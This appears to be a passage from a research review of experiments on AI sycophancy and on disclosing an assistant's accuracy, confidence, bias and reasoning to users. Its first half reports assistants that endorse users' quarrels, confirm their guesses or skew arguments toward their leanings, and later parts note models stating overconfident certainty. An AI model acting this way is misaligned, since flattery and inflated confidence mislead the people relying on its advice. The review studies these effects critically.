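The default agent did about as badly as the one with instructions to confirm people's guesses. Participants who used it rarely found the rule and became slightly more confident anyway. Confidence fell steeply among participants who saw random sequences, which was mostly appropriate because seven in ten of them had not found the rule either. When a fifth version of the agent had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about the sequences, 11.8 percent of participants found the rule.

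Random sequences worked better than ones chosen to contradict the participant, possibly because they rule out more wrong guesses at once. A sequence chosen to break "goes up by two", such as 2-8-14, still fits other wrong guesses, such as "goes up by the same amount each time". If this explanation is right, an assistant that automatically objects to whatever the user has just said is a poor substitute for an impartial one.

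Participants who saw sequences that fitted their guess found the rule at a different rate from those who saw sequences that broke it, but this difference could be due to chance. More participants also dropped out of the random group than out of the others. In that group, 16 percent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent of those who saw fitting sequences. But even if all of those dropouts had failed, about a quarter of the random group would still have found the rule. It is harder to know how far the result extends, because the puzzle took about five minutes and nobody had a stake in the answer. The default agent may also have supplied fitting examples because it treated that as its task in the game.

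### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by measuring how often 11 language models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and they chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51 percent of cases.

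Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from the forum and read a reply that endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. The table shows the effect of the endorsing version relative to the disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

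| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled AI or human | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair covered apologising, taking steps to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smaller but still clear for real conflicts, where people knew more of the story than the AI did. In letters to the other person, three-quarters of participants who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received endorsement. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect.

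The labelling experiment tested a simple process disclosure. All the replies came from an AI, but some participants believed that a person had written theirs. Those who knew that an AI had written their reply trusted it less and rated its quality lower. Yet the label made no detectable difference to how much endorsement affected participants' judgment of the conflict.

A friendly tone made no detectable difference either, but the more objective the adviser seemed to participants, the more its endorsement swayed them. They often described the endorsing AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own side of the story. An adviser that has heard only one account of a quarrel cannot be any of these things about the quarrel itself, and an assistant could tell users this.

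### Agreeable advice that brought people closer together

Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that endorsed people with one that disapproved of them. They had no group that decided without advice, so their results don't show whether talking to an agreeable assistant is worse than talking to nobody. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included such a group and reached a much more favourable conclusion.

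The study's 1,500 participants each faced ten out of 30 decisions, most of them for real money. For example, they decided how much of $3 to give to a stranger, chose how much to invest in a fund, or estimated somebody's tax bill. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning and were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, talk for a few minutes to an assistant designed to resemble ChatGPT, or talk to a version instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

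The ordinary assistant was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given argument when the argument favoured the participant's leaning, and 62 percent of the arguments it raised were on the participant's side. If participants took these arguments at face value, those who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected this result.

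Talking to the ordinary assistant brought the two sides' decisions closer together. Without a conversation, their decisions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures the usual spread of people's decisions). The conversations reduced that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The gap shrank for both moral and non-moral decisions, and for those with and without a correct answer. Only one of the 30 decisions, how much to pay for coffee, showed even weak signs of the gap widening. Where there was a correct answer, the conversations also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

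The more sycophantic version cancelled the effect. With it, 77 percent of the arguments supported the participant's leaning, and the gap between the two sides was about what it would have been with no conversation. In decisions without a correct answer, people shifted their positions less and became more confident after talking to this version than after talking to the ordinary one, a milder form of what happened in the number puzzle.

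People who consult the same adviser tend to converge whether its advice is good or bad, so convergence is not always an improvement. When people decide how much to give a stranger, for example, there is no right amount to converge on. The analysts who adopted Claude Code's preferred methods became more alike too. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary assistant drew users together through its shared information and opinions more than it pushed each user back towards their own view.

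### What could reconcile the findings

Part of the disagreement between the two studies disappears once it is clear what each compared. Cheng and colleagues compared an endorsing assistant with a disapproving one. Suppose people in a quarrel would rate themselves 5 out of 7 for being in the right without any advice. Endorsement might leave them at 5 while disapproval lowers them to 4, or endorsement might raise them to 6 while disapproval leaves them at 5. The measured effect would be one point either way. A neutral adviser might not have settled the matter, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Both studies suggest that people stay closer to their initial view when an assistant is more agreeable.

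The rest may depend on how much the assistant contributes besides agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann offer a simple model of this, which can be illustrated by two people deciding how much of $100 to invest. One leans towards $70 and the other towards $30. The assistant's honest estimate is $50, but it shifts its answer $10 towards what each user seems to want, so it tells the first $60 and the second $40.

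Users who expect this shift will subtract it, and both will conclude that the assistant's unshifted answer is $50. If they give that answer and their own equal weight, they end up at $60 and $40, and the gap between them halves from $40 to $20. Users who take the advice literally are misled a little and end up at $65 and $35, but the gap still narrows to $30. For them, it widens only if the assistant shifts its answer by more than $20, because the recommendation is then more extreme than their original view.

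In general, if w is the weight users give to the advice, β the assistant's shift, β̂ the shift users expect and Δμ the initial gap between them, then the gap changes by

w[2(β − β̂) − Δμ]

A negative result means that people move closer together. The formula implies that sycophancy does no harm on average to users who know exactly how much of it to expect. The data provide some support for this. People who used AI at least weekly converged by about 0.26 standard deviations and less frequent users by about 0.10, possibly because regular users had learned to discount the flattery. But frequency of use was not randomly assigned, so frequent users may differ in other ways.

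The number puzzle is an extreme case of the model. An agent that shows only sequences matching the participant's guess contributes no estimate of its own, so it can't correct the participant. Advice about a quarrel may be nearly as bad, because an assistant can calculate a tax bill itself, but its only information about the quarrel is what the user has chosen to tell it. Conlon and Schwardmann's moral decisions did not have this problem, since the task described everything relevant, and none of them asked people to judge their own past conduct. They acknowledge that sycophancy could do more harm where people's identities are at stake. A good test would repeat the live conversations about real conflicts and add a comparison group that receives no advice.

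If this explanation is right, users need to know how much the assistant is shifting its answer toward their views and whether it has any independent information. A label saying only that assistants tend to agree with their users gives them neither piece of information. Some users already allow for this tendency, and such a label might lead them to discount sound advice.

### Asking instead of telling

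An assistant can only mirror a view it can detect, and users often reveal theirs in how they phrase a request. *Ask Don't Tell*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much the phrasing matters. Researchers wrote yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medical topics, then turned each into statements making the same claim. The parent with the job offer could ask "Is it selfish to take the promotion?" or write "I'm convinced it's selfish to take the promotion."

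Questions produced almost no sycophancy in any of the three models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Statements scored 24 percentage points higher. "I am convinced" produced more sycophancy than "I believe", which produced more than a plain assertion. "I believe" also produced more sycophancy than "the user believes". So an assistant is least likely to challenge the people who most need it, those who have already made up their minds.

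The researchers then had a model rewrite each statement as a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy considerably more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. It worked best when one model rewrote the statement and another, which saw only the question, answered it. Batista and Griffiths' account would predict this, since an assistant that doesn't know the user's hypothesis cannot select evidence to fit it.

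The test used single messages written for it, on matters without a clear factual answer, and AI graders scored the replies. The choice of grader affected the scores more than the topic did, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the size of the gap. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) examined questions that have a correct answer and presented the user's opinion in 21 ways. Models followed the opinion most when the user included them in it, as in "we think", and least when the user attributed it to another AI. A model's general readiness to follow opinions was also distinct from its sensitivity to wording. A developer who publishes a single sycophancy score based on one standard sentence could therefore mislead users about how the assistant will respond to their own wording.

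Rewriting the question to remove the parent's remark that "my kids need me" would make the assistant more impartial but less helpful. The assistant could instead answer the neutral question first and then explain how the parent's priorities change the answer. The parent would see which part of the advice depended on what they had said about themselves.

### Whether people want to be agreed with

Developers have less reason to reduce mirroring if users enjoy it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality than the disapproving ones, trusted the AI more and were about 13 percent more willing to return to it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found a similar preference when 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same model. One version was told to put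 accuracy before agreement, two were told to be agreeable, and one had no special instructions.

Participants rated the accuracy-first version lower for respect (3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the most agreeable version) and were less satisfied with it. They changed their opinion ratings in about 37 percent of discussions, whichever version they talked to. Their confidence fell in 14 percent of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 4 percent of those with the ordinary one, although the evidence for this difference is weaker. An assistant that gives people some reason to doubt themselves may therefore receive lower ratings. However, the instructions changed both the assistant's tone and its willingness to disagree, and participants may have disliked the tone.

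Users also seem to want only so much agreement. Naveed and Fain's agreeable versions were rated no better than the ordinary version, which already agreed with users' stated views more than 70 percent of the time in benchmark tests. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic assistant very slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary assistant.

People may even welcome disagreement if it starts from what they care about. Park and colleagues' participants preferred the chatbot that used their values to argue against the option those values seemed to favour. The chatbot that used their values to argue for that option received 31 percent of choices, and the one that recommended it for other reasons received 29 percent. In one dilemma, a close friend's birthday party fell on the night before a work presentation. The preferred chatbot would advise someone who put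 friendship ahead of achievement to stay at home, arguing that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

This result does not clearly show that people prefer disagreement, because Park and colleagues inferred the favoured option from each participant's values questionnaire and did not ask what the participant would do. Some people may have picked the chatbot because it recommended what they already wanted. The preference also faded when participants chose an adviser for new tasks without seeing its answers. Their choices shifted by about 13 percentage points towards the chatbot that matched both their values and the favoured option. Of the participants who scored much higher on one value than on its rival, 17 percent refused to consult any of the three chatbots, compared with 5 percent of those with more evenly balanced values.

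The birthday example also shows how easily an assistant can use a person's values to argue against their first inclination. An assistant that knows what someone cares about, from the conversation or from stored preferences, can make an appealing case for either option. To judge that case, the user would need to know that the same value also supports the other option.

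## Disclosing accuracy, confidence and known bias

The simplest thing an assistant can disclose about itself is how often it is right. To use that figure, people have to compare it with their own accuracy, which few of them know.

### When an accuracy figure should change a decision

Suppose someone gets 60 percent of a set of yes/no questions right without help and can't tell the assistant's good answers from its bad ones. Whenever they disagree with the assistant, they should follow it if its accuracy is above 60 percent and ignore it if its accuracy is lower.

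The rule works because following the assistant changes the person's answer only when the two disagree. Over 100 questions, an assistant that is 75 percent accurate gets 15 more right than this person does, so it must be right 15 more times than the person on the questions where they disagree. This holds even if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

An accuracy figure should change a person's decision only if their own accuracy lies between what they believed the assistant's accuracy to be and what it actually is. A person who is 60 percent accurate and believes the assistant is 55 percent accurate will keep their own answers. If they learn that the assistant is actually 75 percent accurate, they should switch to its answers, which raises their score from 60 to 75. If the true figure is 58 percent, they should still keep their own.

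| Believed accuracy of the assistant | True accuracy | Score without disclosure | Score with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 75% | 60% | 75% |
| 55% | 58% | 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 70% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

The table is based on the assumption that people know their own accuracy. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time but thinks they are right 80 percent of the time will ignore an assistant that is right 75 percent of the time, even after reading the assistant's correct accuracy figure.

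### A test with a television game show

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested the rule on 545 Americans. Participants read transcripts of the 1950s game show *To Tell the Truth*, in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two of them are lying. They guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts. They then saw an AI's guess for each one and could keep their own or switch. They earned a $3 bonus if their final guess on a randomly chosen transcript was correct.

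GPT-4 made the guesses. The researchers selected the transcripts so that each adviser was right on one, two or three of the five. About half of the participants learned their adviser's accuracy before deciding.

| Adviser's accuracy | Participants' own accuracy | Switched, not told / told | Final accuracy, not told / told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 22% / 14% | 26% / 25% |
| 40% | 41% | 24% / 17% | 38% / 44% |
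| 60% | 37% | 25% / 23% | 48% / 46% |

(The switching figures are shares of all guesses, including those where the AI and the participant already agreed.)

On average, participants expected the AI to be right about 60 percent of the time, whichever adviser they had. The 60 percent figure therefore matched their expectations, and they switched about as often with it as without it. The two lower figures were below what they expected and made them switch less. This fits the rule, as does the finding that participants switched less when they were more confident in their own guess.

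The benefit to participants' decisions is less clear. With the worst adviser, those who knew its accuracy and those who didn't ended up almost equally accurate. Bhattacharya and colleagues count this as a success for disclosure because accuracy fell five points from first guess to final answer among participants who didn't know the figure, but stayed level among those who did. But the group that didn't know had started about six points higher, by chance. Disclosure did significantly improve final answers with the 40 percent adviser. Across all three advisers, there was no detectable difference in final accuracy, which was 37 percent without disclosure and 38 percent with it.

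No adviser exceeded people's expectations, so the experiment did not test a case like the jump from 55 to 75 percent. The results for the best adviser suggest that many people would respond too little. Participants with that adviser were right 37 percent of the time on their own and would have reached 60 percent by always switching to the adviser's answer, but they finished at 46 percent even when they knew the adviser's accuracy. Their average confidence in their own guesses was about 60 percent, so the adviser seemed no more accurate to them than their own guesses.

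*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar shortfall. Participants answered 37 percent of questions correctly on their own and 50 percent after seeing an AI's answers. All of them were told that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time. If it was that accurate on these questions, they would have gained about 39 points by always following it, instead of the 13 they did gain. Because every participant received the accuracy figure, the experiment cannot show whether disclosing it helped.

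### Why an average is not enough

Even a person who applies the rule perfectly can do no better than the more accurate of the two, because the average doesn't show which of the assistant's answers are more likely to be right. Suppose an assistant averages 75 percent, scoring 95 percent on easy questions and 55 percent on an equal number of hard ones, and the person scores 60 percent on both. Always following the assistant gives 75 percent. Following it only on the easy questions gives 77.5 percent, but the person would need to know which questions are easy for the assistant.

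An assistant can state its confidence in each answer. These figures are calibrated if, for example, answers given with 95 percent confidence are right 95 percent of the time. But calibration isn't enough. An assistant that was right 75 percent of the time and put 75 percent confidence on every answer would be perfectly calibrated, yet the user would learn only its average accuracy.

The person also needs to know how much of the assistant's evidence they have already used. A colleague who agrees with you after reading the same report adds less than one who reached the same view from different facts. A large experiment with doctors shows that professionals can get this wrong too.

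### Radiologists who knew the AI was good

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from real patients. Each radiologist worked in four setups, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI gave a probability for each possible medical condition. The researchers based the correct answers on the combined opinions of five experienced chest radiologists, since many of these conditions have no definitive test.

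Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's performance and how it compared with radiologists in earlier research. They also saw its output for 50 example patients, learned that it used only the X-ray, and had to pass a comprehension test. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, and only 16 percent of them later said they thought it was inaccurate.

The AI's predictions cut the average distance between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18 percent, but did not make the radiologists' estimates more accurate on average. Access to the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced errors by 4 percent. The AI improved accuracy when it confidently predicted that a patient did not have a condition, and reduced accuracy when its prediction was uncertain. It also improved the accuracy of radiologists who were unsure themselves, and reduced the accuracy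 of those who, without it, had been confident that nothing was wrong.

More information should not make a good reasoner worse, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake. They modelled how the radiologists combined the two sources:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds of disease, given what the radiologist already knows. Someone who combined the AI's evidence with their own knowledge correctly would give each a weight of 1. The best-fitting weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence (b) and 0.87 for the radiologist's own knowledge (d). AI evidence that should have quadrupled the odds therefore multiplied them by only about 1.4 (4 to the power of 0.26).

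The harm came from the radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen. If they had only given it too little weight, it would still have helped them a little. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition, and a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance at 50 percent. The AI's estimate from the same image is 30 percent. A lower estimate from a second reader of the same image is usually a reason to lower one's own. But a radiologist who treats the 30 percent as separate evidence will compare it with the 10 percent base rate, so it will seem to be evidence of the condition. At full weight, it would raise the radiologist's estimate from 50 to 79 percent. At the weight these radiologists gave the AI, it would still raise the estimate to about 59 percent.

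Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this mistake led radiologists in the wrong direction in about a fifth of assessments, and in those cases the AI did make them less accurate. Paying some participants for accuracy made no significant difference. Because everyone saw the performance figures, the experiment can't isolate their effect. It does show that people can know an assistant is accurate, know what information it uses, see its confidence in every case, and still gain nothing from it on average. To benefit, the radiologists would also have needed to know how to combine its estimate with their own.

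### How language models express confidence

The radiologists' AI calculated its probabilities directly from the image, whereas chatbots usually state their confidence by generating text, as they do everything else. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a version of GPT-3 that researchers trained to attach figures such as "61%" to its answers. It also reports evidence that models' stated confidence tends to be too high and partly imitates how people write about confidence in the training data, instead of reflecting how uncertain the answer is.

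Overconfidence of this kind can mislead a user who follows the decision rule correctly. If an assistant reports 90 percent confidence but is right on only 60 percent of such answers, a user who would be right 70 percent of the time alone will follow it, and their accuracy on those answers will fall from 70 to 60 percent.

A system that is well calibrated on average can still be poorly calibrated in particular fields. Answers marked "80 percent" might be right 95 percent of the time in history and 65 percent in tax law. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration may not carry over to specialised fields, and that users may trust a precise number too much even where it is accurate overall.

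Words are less precise than numbers. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which compares percentages, category labels and ordinary phrases in chatbot answers, notes that people differ widely in what they understand by "very confident". A user who takes it to mean 70 percent and one who takes it to mean 95 percent could make opposite decisions based on the same disclosure.

Research reviewed in *When Should I Trust This?* found that phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." affect both how much people trust a model and how much they rely on it. *U-Lens* (2026) adds that expressions of uncertainty can also change how well people do at a task. It is less clear whether a low confidence score stops people from following a recommendation. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) cites one study in which high confidence scores made people more willing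 to rely on a system, and another in which people followed recommendations that the system had marked as low-confidence.

A confidence figure has no clear meaning for a question without a right answer, such as whether the parent should take the promotion. The assistant could more usefully give its confidence on a factual point, for example by saying it is 80 percent sure the pay rise would cover the childcare.

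### Telling people that a model is biased

An assistant's errors may also be biased in a known direction. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when people learn of such a bias. Its 350 participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model deliberately biased against women. One version of the model used the applicant's gender, and the other used the applicant's university, which served as a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

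Participants judged ten applicants, read a disclosure, and judged ten more. In each set of ten, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay. The disclosure gave the two approval rates and explained that the women's rate should be at least 80 percent of the men's, but was about 65 percent with this model. Some participants who saw applicants' universities were also told which ones were associated with women. Throughout the task, some participants saw a chart showing how much each detail had counted for or against the applicant.

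For the version that used universities, the results were:

| Change | People saw the model as less fair | People approved women and men more equally |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the chart alone | No clear change | No, less equally |
| Disclosing the bias, no chart | No clear change | No clear change |
| Disclosing the bias and the link to gender, no chart | Yes | No clear change |
| Disclosing the bias, with chart | Yes | Yes |
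| Disclosing the bias and the link to gender, with chart | Yes | Yes |
| Chart and both disclosures, compared with none of them | Yes | No clear change |

Without the chart, disclosing the bias and its link to gender made people see the model as less fair but did not detectably make their approvals more equal. It also made their predictions less accurate, because they more often expected applicants who were likely to pay late to repay on time. With the chart, disclosure made decisions more equal and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. But the chart itself had made decisions less equal, so the disclosures mostly offset its effect. People with the chart and both disclosures treated women no more equally than people with neither the chart nor the disclosures.

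When the model used gender openly, the chart helped people notice the unfairness but still led them to approve fewer women. Disclosing the bias then raised women's approvals, but not by enough relative to men's to clearly improve equality.

Some participants accepted the bias. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to", and another that an AI usually does better than a professional, "let alone an amateur like me". One participant supported the model's approval of a man because, according to the AI, men are more likely to repay. Others wanted to correct the bias but didn't know how. A participant who thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college said they could not tell from the application whether the prediction was discriminatory.

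To equalise the approvals, participants in this second group had to overturn one of the model's three rejections of women. From the disclosure, they could learn that the model rejected too many women overall, but not which of the three it would have approved as a man. The chart came closer to identifying her, because it showed how much each applicant's university had counted against them.

Everyone in the study read a disclosure about bias after judging the first ten, so no group judged the second ten without one. Some of the change could come from practice, or from survey questions about fairness that participants also answered after the first ten.

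### The parole experiment

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white, to grant or deny parole to candidates based on real criminal records. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a chart showing which ethnic group the AI was biased against and how strongly.

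The researchers measured how far each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, in either direction. The average gap fell from 27 percentage points when participants worked alone to 17 with the AI and 11 with the chart. The gap between men and women fell similarly, although the chart did not mention sex.

Chance could produce nearly all of this. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. One extra mistake creates a gap of 25 points over 8 decisions, where there are only four candidates from each ethnic group, and a gap of about 6 points over 32. The last row of the table shows the average gap to expect from unbiased people who are right 60 percent of the time, the same accuracy as these participants.

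| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Measured gap by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Measured gap by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation before the study that the unequal numbers would not matter, but the calculation above suggests that they matter a great deal. The share of parole denials that were correct also rose, from 45 percent without the chart to 63 percent with it, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60 percent. That rise may have the same cause, since somebody who denies parole only once or twice can easily score zero on this measure.

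Participants also had no real bias to correct, because the researchers balanced the AI's recommendations across groups and generated the charts at random to keep control of the experiment. The charts did not detectably change how often people agreed with the AI (59 percent without them, 57 percent with them), and they made the system harder to use. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65 percent of the time and its direction 60 percent of the time. A repeat with equal numbers of decisions and a biased model would be a much better test.

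### Warnings about AI error

A biased assistant can affect decisions that people later make without it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had students classify images of tissue as healthy or diseased according to whether most cells were dark or light. Their simulated AI was right on 50 of the 60 images and always wrong on the other ten. In those ten, the cells were split 40 to 60, and anyone who looked carefully could still see the right answer.

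In the first experiment, the 85 students who used the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of those ten images, compared with 0.7 among the 84 who worked alone. In a later experiment, the AI's advice stopped after 60 images, and students who had used it kept making its mistakes. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* likewise found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased.

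In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the task with 175 students to see whether disclosure could prevent this. Some read that the AI was correct 80 percent of the time, some that it was wrong 20 percent of the time, and the rest received no figure. The two figures are equivalent, but students who read about the errors followed fewer wrong recommendations and picked up less of the AI's bias. The decision rule can't explain this difference, because the rule depends only on the number. Mentioning errors may have prompted students to look at the images for themselves.

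The wording may matter less in other settings. Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Kim and Song in which people working on a survival puzzle were less likely to accept an AI's advice when they were shown a figure than when they were not, whichever way the figure was worded.

A general warning that AI can make errors and be biased also reduced the transfer of bias in a second experiment. A third experiment added a group without AI, whose members still made fewer mistakes than the students who had the AI and the warning.

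These conditions were favourable for a warning because anyone who looked again could count on seeing the right answer, whereas a doctor who looks again at an ambiguous scan may still be unsure. The warnings also omitted the most useful fact about this AI, that all its mistakes were on images with a nearly even mix of cells. Students told that the AI was "wrong 20 percent of the time" had reason to doubt every answer a little. If they had known where the errors were, they could have checked only those ten images and relied on the AI for the other 50.

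### Source labels, true and false

An assistant can also disclose that it is an AI. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, tested source labels on 285 American adults, using eight personal finance scenarios. For each scenario, they wrote advice with the same facts, figures and recommendation in three styles: a neutral, analytical one typical of an AI, a structured one typical of a financial planner, and a chatty one typical of an online forum. Participants saw the advice with correct labels, false labels or no labels, and rated it on ten scales.

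Style affected participants' ratings more than labels did. Without labels, participants rated the planner's style above the AI's on eight of the ten scales, including how much they would trust and rely on the advice. The only clear effect of correct labels was a higher rating for how well the advice fitted the person's situation.

False labels had a larger effect. When advice in the AI style was labeled as coming from a planner or forum, its ratings for fit and overall quality each rose by 0.42 standard deviations. The planner's lead over the AI in fit also shrank. A false label can therefore make the same advice seem better, and the reader has no way to notice. However, ratings for trust and intended reliance did not clearly change, and nobody in the study made a real financial decision.

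In studies that measured what people went on to think or do, source labels had little effect. In Cheng and colleagues' study of quarrels, an AI label lowered trust in a reply but did not detectably reduce its influence. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe an experiment by Leib and colleagues (2024) in which participants could earn more by lying about a die roll. Advice that encouraged lying increased it, whether or not participants knew if the advice came from a person or an AI.

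By the decision rule, this is the effect to expect from a label that gives no information about quality. "Written by AI" could describe an assistant that is right 40 percent of the time or 95 percent of the time. A label matters more when people would otherwise believe a qualified person vouches for the advice, because without it they may skip checks they would make on an AI.

### Details that people can act on

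In an online game by Solans and colleagues, over 400 participants chose places to drill for oil on a map of forest and desert. Drilling in forest carried an environmental cost, and the score was the value of the oil minus these costs. Some players had an adviser that ignored the costs, and they were told so. They could easily correct for this flaw because they could see the forest on the map.

Players relied on the adviser roughly in line with its accuracy, and Solans and colleagues found no general tendency to follow it too much or too little. After every choice, the game also showed players how much oil they had found, so they could learn how good the suggestions were. Their answers in a later survey reflected the adviser's accuracy less well than their behaviour did. Everyone with a biased adviser knew about the bias, so the experiment doesn't show how much the disclosure contributed.

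The same kind of detail could help the parent with the job offer. Suppose the promotion pays $6,000 more a year after tax, and the assistant estimates the extra childcare at $5,200. A notice that the assistant can make mistakes gives the parent no reason to change either figure. A statement that its estimates are usually within 20 percent is better, because it shows that childcare could cost more than the pay rise. The most useful disclosure would be that the estimate leaves out school holidays, which typically add about $1,100. The parent can then see that the total of about $6,300 exceeds the pay rise, and can check the holiday cost because the answer depends on it.

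For the loan model, a comparable disclosure would state that this applicant's prediction would change from "late" to "on time" if she had attended a different university. Goyal and colleagues did not test such a disclosure, but it would show the lender which rejection to reconsider, which an approval ratio cannot do. The developer would need to know in advance which details stand in for gender, and would have to rerun the model for each applicant with such a detail changed. A developer who knows which details those are could often correct the model instead, but a lender who bought the model may not be able to.

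## Showing the assistant's reasoning

Many assistants work through a problem in writing before they answer, and some show the user this text, which researchers call a chain of thought. The chain of thought could contain details the user can act on. If the parent with the job offer reads "childcare: 40 weeks at $130", they can see that the estimate leaves out the school holidays. The text may also include doubts or contradictions that suggest the answer is wrong.

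When an assistant gives reasons for an answer, it is also arguing for that answer. A user who can't check a fluent argument may simply accept it, and a user who knows a fact that the assistant lacks may give that fact too little weight.

### An experiment with one missing fact

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested these possibilities on 752 people who played hiring managers. In the first 20 rounds, participants saw a candidate's scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience. In the next 20, they also saw a score for personality fit, which represented what a manager learns by meeting someone. The AI never had this score, and the researchers told participants so before the second half.

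Participants and the AI learned from the same ten past hiring decisions. The correct decisions came from a formula that weighted education at 1, experience at 1.2 and personality at 1.5. The researchers chose these weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people who lacked the personality score and less accurate than people who had it.

Participants decided on each candidate before and after seeing the AI's recommendation. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision but didn't learn which ones were correct. One group saw the message "AI is thinking" and then the recommendation. A second group also saw a brief line of reasoning, and a third saw three lines of reasoning that led to the same recommendation.

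| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, without the personality score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with the personality score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the score (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups agreed with the AI less often and became much more accurate once they had a fact the AI lacked. But the groups that saw the AI's reasoning still agreed with it more often than the group that saw none, and their accuracy improved less. The length of the reasoning had no detectable effect on agreement.

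These effects are small. Over 20 candidates, four extra points of agreement amount to less than one candidate. The largest difference in accuracy gain, 3.2 points, is about two-thirds of a candidate, or 5 cents in bonus payments. Even that overstates the harm, because the gain is the change in accuracy from the first half of the experiment to the second. Chen and colleagues report that showing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when following the AI was sensible, so part of the smaller gain comes from higher initial accuracy.

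However, the agreement figures include the candidates on whom the participant and the AI agreed from the beginning. If they initially disagreed on 30 of 100 candidates, four extra agreements would be 13 percent of the cases in which the advice could have changed the decision.

### Why deciding first did not prevent the effect

Making people decide first ensures they form their own judgment, but they can still abandon it when they read an argument against it. Telling them the AI lacks a fact gives them a reason to discount its advice but doesn't show them how much to discount it. Chen and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's reasoning made participants overrate its ability.

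Another possible explanation is that participants counted the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with the X-rays. Suppose a candidate who scores 3 on everything has an even chance of being a correct hire. The experiment's weights then give

log(odds) = 1 × (education − 3) + 1.2 × (experience − 3) + 1.5 × (personality − 3)

A candidate with scores of 1, 3 and 5 gets −2 + 0 + 3 = 1, which is a 73 percent chance, so the participant should hire. The AI does not have the personality score of 5, so it recommends rejection and cites the candidate's weak education. A participant who has already allowed for the weak education, but subtracts another 2 because the AI mentioned it, gets −1, which is a 27 percent chance, and rejects a good candidate. This can happen even if every statement in the AI's reasoning is true. The experiment did not test this explanation, but a researcher could test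 it by limiting the AI's reasoning to evidence that the participant had not seen.

### Raw reasoning and tidy summaries

The participants did not see the AI's raw reasoning, which was too long to read in the time available. For the extensive version, the researchers had a language model condense it into three reasons "that support the final decision". This removed much of what might have helped people catch errors, such as false starts and evidence for the other option. Commercial chatbots also tend to show abbreviated reasoning, so the experiment is a fair test of what many users see, but it is weaker evidence about showing the full text.

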